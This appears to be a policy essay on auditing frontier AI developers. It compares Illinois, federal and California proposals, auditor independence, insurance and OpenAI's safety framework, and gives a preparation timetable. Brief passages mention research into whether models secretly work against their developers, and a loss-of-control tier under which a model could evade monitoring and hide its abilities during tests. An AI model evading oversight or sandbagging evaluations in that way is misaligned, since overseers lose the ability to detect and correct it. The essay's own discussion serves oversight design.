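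Licensing would give the trade groups much of what they have asked for. In a letter opposing AB 1405, California's bill to register AI auditors, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA wanted auditors to have certification, independence, a duty of confidentiality and clear standards, and to face legal consequences for negligence. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a negligent verification organisation could lose its licence, but nobody could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, though, few firms might accept work in which a single mistake could bankrupt them.

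The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill uses specialists' expertise and competition, while the Department of Commerce sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only when a catastrophe is imminent. This understates the department's job, because the Under Secretary would have to judge whether each applicant's tests were good enough, which is close to writing a safety standard. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. When Congress created the PCAOB to oversee company auditors, it provided for a board, a staff and a levy to pay for them. The fee in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering developers.

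### Connecticut's pilot and California's commission

Connecticut has already passed a law to pilot verification organisations. According to AI Frontiers, the pilot will last several years, and the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a company if it were sued, though the company could still lose. CCIA had cited Connecticut as a state that was studying the question before acting, but the pilot should also produce real certificates, which Illinois could learn from. If participation is voluntary, the pilot will provide less information about the worst developers, because those with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to apply.

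AI Frontiers describes California's SB 813 as a stronger version of the same bargain. Developers that met the standards of an accredited private body would have gained protection against lawsuits. The essay reports that the bill failed, but only this version seems to have failed. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 had no such protection, and the governor signed SB 813 in September.

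The July version created a commission to write standards for AI auditors. Its seven members included two from businesses that develop or use AI, an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board. They would write one kind of standard for compliance with state law and another for systems that go well beyond it, and review both every year. The commission could also recommend suspending an auditor for conflicts of interest or false reports, under procedures it would develop. But California doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so few of them might use the commission's standards, even if the standards were good.

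The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that no seven people could know enough about every field from health care to transport, and complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advice or a condition of complying with other laws. Both points are reasonable, and the commission would need expert working groups. But the Chamber's earlier letter on AB 1405 had listed the lack of standards among the reasons AI audits weren't ready. If the Chamber opposes audits until there is a standard, and also opposes the body that would write one, both could be delayed for a long time in California.

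### Evaluators assigned by the state

California's latest bill, AB 1 (the Assure Act), would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

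AB 1 would also set some of the criteria. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it. Corvane, the invented company whose engineers used an unassessed model for six months, would have broken this rule, and its auditor could have cited the law instead of its own criterion. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be or what result would be acceptable, so evaluators might still disagree about a company that did a poor assessment.

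California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring the bill, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses it. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would apply to models trained with a tenth of the computing power that the Illinois act requires, and would treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. State officials could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident, so an evaluator's warning could lead to action within days.

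State assignment would prevent auditor-shopping. Pellam, the invented developer with the strict auditor, couldn't switch to Ostrey's lenient one the following year. The state could also tell all its evaluators to use the same cut-offs, which would make their findings easier to compare. State assignment would do less to stop evaluators from adopting the outlook of the people they work beside, unless the state regularly moved them between companies. An unwilling governor could weaken the system by assigning evaluators with little experience. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would probably override much of AB 1.

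### Who picks the auditor and who pays

The main criticism of verification organisations is that the companies they judge would usually choose and pay them. AI Frontiers argues that this gives an organisation a financial reason to be lenient.

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a similar system. They argue that legislators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with it. In their view, private organisations are closer to the work and would compete to check it well.

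Whether this is right depends on what the organisations compete for. A developer may want a thorough assessment if it expects customers or courts to take the result seriously. But if every licensed organisation's approval counts equally, the developer does best by hiring the most lenient one. Competition would then push all of them towards the lowest standard the government would accept, and the quality of the audits would depend on how strictly the government enforced its licences.

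In a June 2026 policy proposal that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic recommended government funding or a shared pool of money for evaluators, so that none of them depended on a single developer. This would help, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to please the developer that invites it. An auditor that someone else has picked is in a stronger position even if the developer pays, provided the fee is fixed and the developer can't dismiss the auditor. Choosing the auditor therefore gives a developer more influence than paying does. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both ban fees that depend on the result, but this doesn't address the influence a developer gets from choosing its auditor.

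Another approach leaves the choice with the developer but makes leniency risky for the auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the files of firms that audit listed companies and can punish poor work. An inspector who read the files on Pellam and Ostrey could ask both auditors to justify their cut-offs, and the supervisor could then write a common rule. However, the supervisor would have to compete with auditors and developers for staff who understand frontier models. With so few developers to audit, there might be only two or three auditing firms, and the supervisor might hesitate to ban one.

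AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to check carefully, and it can charge a careless developer more. Insurance also doesn't need an agreed safety standard, because insurers that disagree about a developer can each quote a different price. If the prices were public, outsiders could learn from them.

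The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because every policy has a limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion in damage. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, but society's is $100 million. The premium would reflect only a hundredth of the expected damage, and the insurer would have far too little reason to inspect the developer's defences. Insurers would also have to set prices without any record of AI catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would probably work better for moderate harms, such as a model that deletes a client's records, than for the risks that the Illinois act covers.

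### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The best argument for letting a government set the limit is that a catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model or agreed to the risk, and neither a developer nor its auditor can claim to speak for them. A public limit would also make audits easier to compare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft in a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes. He wanted compulsory testing and auditing, with power to block the release of models that fell short of high standards.

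Hadfield and Ball's point about expertise is a stronger objection to the government writing the tests than to it setting the limit. A legislature can decide that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack must stay below a certain figure without understanding how a model works, but it needs experts to judge whether a particular test can show that the chance is below that figure. The government could therefore set the limit while licensed organisations developed the tests and replaced them as models changed. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this division of work, but it has a formula where the limit should be.

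Whoever writes the standard will need help from developers, who hold most of the evidence about their models, and this gives developers a chance to shape the rules. The companies that signed the accord are to draw up their own best practices. The FRONTIER Act requires each safety policy to explain how it incorporates widely accepted industry methods, so common practice could become the standard even where it is poor. If most developers took a week to investigate a security alert, a standard based on that practice would allow a week, even if that was far too slow.

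Keeping developers out of the discussion would produce rules that nobody could apply. A better safeguard is to let them give evidence but not vote, and to publish what each of them asked for alongside the reasons for the final rule, so that outsiders can see which companies argued for each provision.

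## How auditors and developers prepare for each kind of audit

Developers can't wait for Congress or California to decide who will write a standard. The Illinois act requires the largest developers to hire an auditor from January 2028. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

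Both kinds of audit go through the same stages, from when the auditor accepts the work to the published report. In a policy-compliance audit, most of the effort goes into finding records that prove what the developer did. In a comprehensive audit, the auditor also has to write criteria, test models and question staff, so the auditor and developer need more time and have more to negotiate.

### Choosing an auditor

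Before accepting the work, an auditor checks its ties to the developer. Illinois bans either side from holding a financial interest in the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on one client for much of their income. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditing laboratory with a yearly income of $4 million would exceed that limit with a single $1 million audit, while the same fee would be a tiny share of a large accounting firm's income. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

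Critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Many people in that movement consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. When an auditor with these ties judges whether safeguards are adequate, a sceptical reader may suspect the auditor of exaggerating the danger. The ties matter less in a policy-compliance audit, where the records show whether a test came before a release. Publishing the criteria in advance and including people with different views would probably reassure sceptical readers more than having auditors declare their beliefs.

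Latham & Watkins expects few firms to combine audit experience with knowledge of AI safety. In a policy-compliance audit, an accounting firm could lead and hire specialists to interpret the test results. In a comprehensive audit, specialists would do most of the work, so an evaluation laboratory may be better suited to lead and hire accountants to check the records. Anthropic already uses different kinds of evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR.

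People who recently left a developer know where to look for problems but may still own its shares or feel loyal to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests hiring them for narrow technical tasks, with any shareholdings disclosed, instead of letting them lead the audit.

### How many auditors there are and what they cost

No one seems to have published a count of the people or firms qualified to audit a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, insurers and philanthropists fund public reports on auditors' capacity, issued at least quarterly.

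Current projects give some idea of how much labour a comprehensive audit might take. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo Research planned to place six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models secretly work against their developers. If all six worked full-time, that would be two years of one person's work on a single question. If six developers each bought the same assessment every year, it would take 12 full-time specialists. OpenAI also chose METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire for the programme. METR works with Anthropic too, so developers are already drawing on some of the same people.

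CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that many businesses voluntarily hire outside vendors to audit their AI systems. Those vendors could supply people who know how to collect evidence about software, but checking a bank's loan model wouldn't prepare them to judge a test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon.

*Frontier AI Auditing* attaches "very high uncertainty" to its cost estimates, which start at $300,000. There appears to be no published price for an Illinois audit and no estimate of what a developer would spend on its own staff. The auditor's fee could be the smaller part of the total cost, as it was in the first year of audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

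### Putting the scope in writing

OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing the scope of the assessment within three weeks of OpenAI signing its agreements with the four assessors. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", Faisal reports. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September, when he promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

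A contract that listed the models, training stages, dates and kinds of records would make such a dispute easier to settle. It should also name someone outside both organisations to resolve disagreements about access, so that a developer can't win by stalling until the auditor's time runs out.

The law sets a minimum scope for the Illinois audit, so a developer can't use the audit contract to exclude a model that its policy covers. A voluntary comprehensive audit has no such minimum, so the auditor should insist on the right to widen the scope in case it learns halfway through that hundreds of employees use a model nobody had mentioned.

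The auditor should settle the criteria and the rules for grading failures at the same time. Even in a policy-compliance audit, this includes deciding which version of which document applies.

### OpenAI's framework as audit criteria

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), shows how hard it can be to settle the audit criteria. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, a July piece by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), describes California, New York and Illinois as moving towards a common baseline. But the framework names only California's law and the European code of practice among the rules it was designed to meet. OpenAI would have to adopt the framework, or a later version, as its Illinois policy.

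OpenAI's framework touches on all ten topics that Illinois will require. Its coverage is weakest on outside assessors, whom OpenAI "may" consult, and on internal use, which it covers only "in some cases". An auditor could easily test some of its clauses but could barely test others.

| What OpenAI commits to or describes | What a policy-compliance auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Publishing material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Compare the dates of successive versions with the changelog |
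| Assessing the framework at least once every 12 months | Ask for the dated assessment |
| Testing models before release against performance levels set in advance | Check that OpenAI recorded the levels before it saw the results |
| Protecting unreleased model weights with encryption, multi-party approval and logging | Inspect the settings and access logs |
| Not releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | Check that a written justification exists, but not whether the level is right |
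| Possibly seeking advice from outside experts | List the clause as impossible to break |

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers, numbered one to three, for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a campaign group that brought a complaint, argues that this broke California's AI safety law, which requires developers to follow their own policies. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older document includes no assessment of loss of control.

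Each side can cite part of the wording. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for every category of risk before accepting a model's remaining risk, and that it documents the results in the report California requires. However, it commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and never plainly promises to publish them. An auditor could ask for the internal record to check whether OpenAI reviewed the loss-of-control tiers before releasing Astra. If it did, the dispute would be about publication, and if it didn't, the auditor would have good grounds to report a material deviation.

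The auditor would also have to decide how much of the Preparedness Framework to include in the audit criteria. OpenAI names only the newer document as its policy under California law, but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. The contract should specify whether the criteria include that appendix.

A comprehensive auditor could also question the tiers themselves. OpenAI defines the highest loss-of-control tier partly by a model's ability to evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect. A model at this tier might therefore hide its abilities during the tests. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had. The auditor might recommend that OpenAI always do this for loss of control.

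### Preparing the developer

A developer should begin by listing everything it has promised. Each entry needs the promise's exact wording, the employee responsible, the record that would prove compliance, and where the company keeps that record. A list for OpenAI's framework would include "review the loss-of-control tiers before release". If nobody could name the responsible employee or find the record, the company would learn of the problem before a campaign group did.

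The developer can then hold a trial audit, in which someone who didn't work on the latest release tries to prove from records alone that the company kept each promise. For a comprehensive audit, the trial should also include an attack on the safeguards and interviews with engineers. Latham & Watkins recommend documenting who can escalate a safety incident, who oversees severe risks at board level and how the company approves changes to its policy. An auditor will want evidence that these people have used their powers, such as the minutes of a meeting at which one of them delayed a release.

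A trial audit produces a list of failures, which creates legal risk. Cooley warns that regulators could use an audit report as a roadmap and that it could become evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. In the United States, privilege generally keeps a company's requests for legal advice confidential, so a developer might have its lawyers commission the trial audit to let staff discuss failures candidly. But privilege covers the advice, not the underlying facts, so the company can't hide an incomplete test log by sending it to a lawyer. It may also lose the protection if it shows the advice to the auditor. The developer should therefore keep legal analysis separate from test results, logs and records of repairs. This matters even more in a comprehensive audit, where the auditor will ask why managers accepted a risk. A company that discussed the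 question only with its lawyers would have little to show the auditor without risking privilege.

### Rewriting vague promises

The trial audit will also reveal promises too vague to check. OpenAI, for example, could rewrite its clause about outside experts to read, "Before we release a model that reaches a new risk tier, an outside evaluator will test its safeguards and give us a written report." A promise to ask one expert for comments every January would be just as easy to audit, but it might commit a company to less than it already does in practice.

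To avoid weakening a promise by accident, the developer can apply the old and new wording to its last few releases. If the new wording would have required less testing or allowed a release that the old one blocked, it is weaker. The developer should also compare the new wording with what staff did, because they may have followed good practices that a vague clause doesn't spell out and that are worth writing down.

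It also matters when a developer explains how it interprets its safety commitments. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used the safety report published alongside the model to clarify the clause about extra safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company also admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods, although its reading of the clause depended on this. Even if OpenAI had always meant the clause this way, readers couldn't tell its clarification from an exemption. It could have avoided the problem by publishing the interpretation, the tests and the passing scores before it had results for the model.

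California has not yet decided how detailed these policies should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. A developer that uses one policy in several states could avoid having to rewrite it again by making it specific now.

### Access and evidence

Illinois allows a developer to stop the auditor from keeping copies of files. If a developer does this, the contract should let the auditor keep a list of what it read and return to the same files later. Otherwise, nobody could check the auditor's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using monitored laptops and secure reading rooms, and dividing the work so that no single auditor sees every secret.

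A policy-compliance auditor may need little more than this. A comprehensive auditor also has to run tests, including on versions of a model without safeguards, and the developer shouldn't be able to watch, because engineers who saw the questions could train the next model on them. The developer should promise not to do this, and the auditor can add distinctive marker text to the tests to help reveal a breach. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

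For routine events, the auditor can base its sample size on the failure rate it wants to detect. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, it needs about 3/*p* records, where *p* is the share of records with a failure. For a failure rate of 1%, it needs about 300 records. In a comprehensive audit, the auditor should look first where a failure would do the most damage.

Auditors should grade each failure by what it could have changed. Publishing a policy change three days after a 30-day deadline would usually be minor. Skipping a promised safety test should count as material even if a later test finds no problem, because managers approved the release without the information they had promised to get. In a comprehensive audit, the auditor also has to grade weaknesses that break no promise, such as a filter that an attacker can bypass in an hour.

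Missing evidence can have several causes, and the auditor should report which one applies. If the policy required a record that staff never made, that is a deviation. If the developer has the record but refuses to show it, the auditor should follow the rules for refusals that both sides agreed on at the start. If the auditor ran out of time, it should say so. In a comprehensive audit, the auditor can treat poor record-keeping as a weakness in its own right, since a company without logs can't investigate its own incidents.

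### From the draft to the public response

The developer should see a draft of the audit report so that it can correct mistakes, for example by proving that a test date is wrong or supplying a result the auditor missed. It shouldn't be able to negotiate a softer verdict, such as changing "failed" to "has room for improvement". *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends documenting the developer's comments and, where appropriate, including them in the final record. In a comprehensive audit, the developer will probably dispute more of the judgements, and readers should be able to see both sides' arguments.

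Illinois gives a developer 30 days to publish after it receives the report, but the act doesn't mention drafts. A developer could postpone publication by repeatedly asking for revisions. The contract should therefore set a date for the auditor to deliver the final report, even if the two sides still disagree.

The conclusion should be hard to misread even when someone quotes it alone. "The developer passed its safety audit" would mislead almost everyone. A policy-compliance auditor could write:

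> The developer substantially complied with its safety policy for the two models it released between January and September 2028. We did not assess whether the limits in that policy are safe. Our conclusion does not cover later versions of either model.

A comprehensive auditor should add the criteria it used, its assurance level and the changes that would make the report out of date.

The auditor and developer can agree on redactions more easily before anyone knows the findings. The contract can list what the developer may remove, such as network addresses or details of a dangerous experiment, and the auditor can put as much of this as possible in a separate annex so that the published report needs fewer redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the auditor also confirm that the company's public summary is fair. The Illinois act doesn't require this check, but the check would stop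 a developer from leaving the worst finding out of the summary. The act does require the developer to keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

In its public response, the developer should accept or dispute each finding, and set a date and name a responsible manager for each repair, so that the next auditor can check whether the repairs were made. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also raises the question of how a failure should affect development and release. The developer and auditor should settle this before the audit, for example by agreeing that the developer won't offer a model to new customers until its tests are complete.

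### A timetable for the first Illinois audit

A developer that already qualifies could prepare as follows. Illinois sets only the two January dates and the 30 days for publication.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | File the first disclosure statement with the state |
| By March 2027 | Finish the inventory of promises and approach possible auditors |
| April–June 2027 | Hold a trial audit of the latest release and repair gaps in the logs |
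| July–September 2027 | Rewrite vague clauses and agree on the auditor's scope, access and redactions |
| October–December 2027 | Test the secure reading room and have the board approve the policy |
| 1 January 2028 | Begin following the published Illinois policy, and start the audit |
| January–September 2028 | Give the auditor records of each release as it happens |
| October 2028 | Correct factual errors in the draft |
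| 15 November 2028 | Receive the final report |
| By 15 December 2028 | Publish the summary, the redacted report and a response |

A growing company may have much less time to prepare. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and would have to hire an auditor from 1 April. It would need a policy as soon as it qualified, so it should start preparing before its revenue passes the threshold.

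If Congress or a state later required a comprehensive audit, the developer could reuse its inventory, reading room and release records. It would also need a list of every important internal model, records of how it used its computing power, and a written argument that each model's remaining risk was acceptable. It would have to give the auditor access to models and staff, and should budget for a higher fee. The developer should start keeping the computing records in 2027, because it can't reliably recreate them later.

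### Preparing for the auditor instead of for safety

A developer can make its audit easier by promising less. To discourage this, the auditor could publish a list of every commitment the company has removed or weakened since the previous year. The company's board could also require the head of safety to sign any such change and give reasons before it takes effect. A comprehensive audit reduces the temptation, since the auditor can still examine a risk after the company deletes its promise about it.

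A developer can also look for a lenient auditor. Until a government or supervisor chooses the auditor, the developer's independent directors could appoint one for a fixed term of perhaps three years, so that managers can't replace it after one bad report. If the company changes auditors early, it should publish the reasons and let the departing firm respond. American listed companies already have to disclose disagreements with an auditor who leaves. These safeguards matter most in comprehensive audits, which leave more to the auditor's judgement.

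Staff may produce documents for the auditor that don't help make models safer, which leaves engineers less time to investigate strange test results. The developer should rely where it can on records that the work already produces, such as access logs and test results, and should drop any new form that nobody uses to make a decision. The auditor can ask engineers which documents they would keep if the audits ended. In a comprehensive audit, it can also run unannounced tests, such as reporting an invented security incident late on a Friday and timing the company's response.
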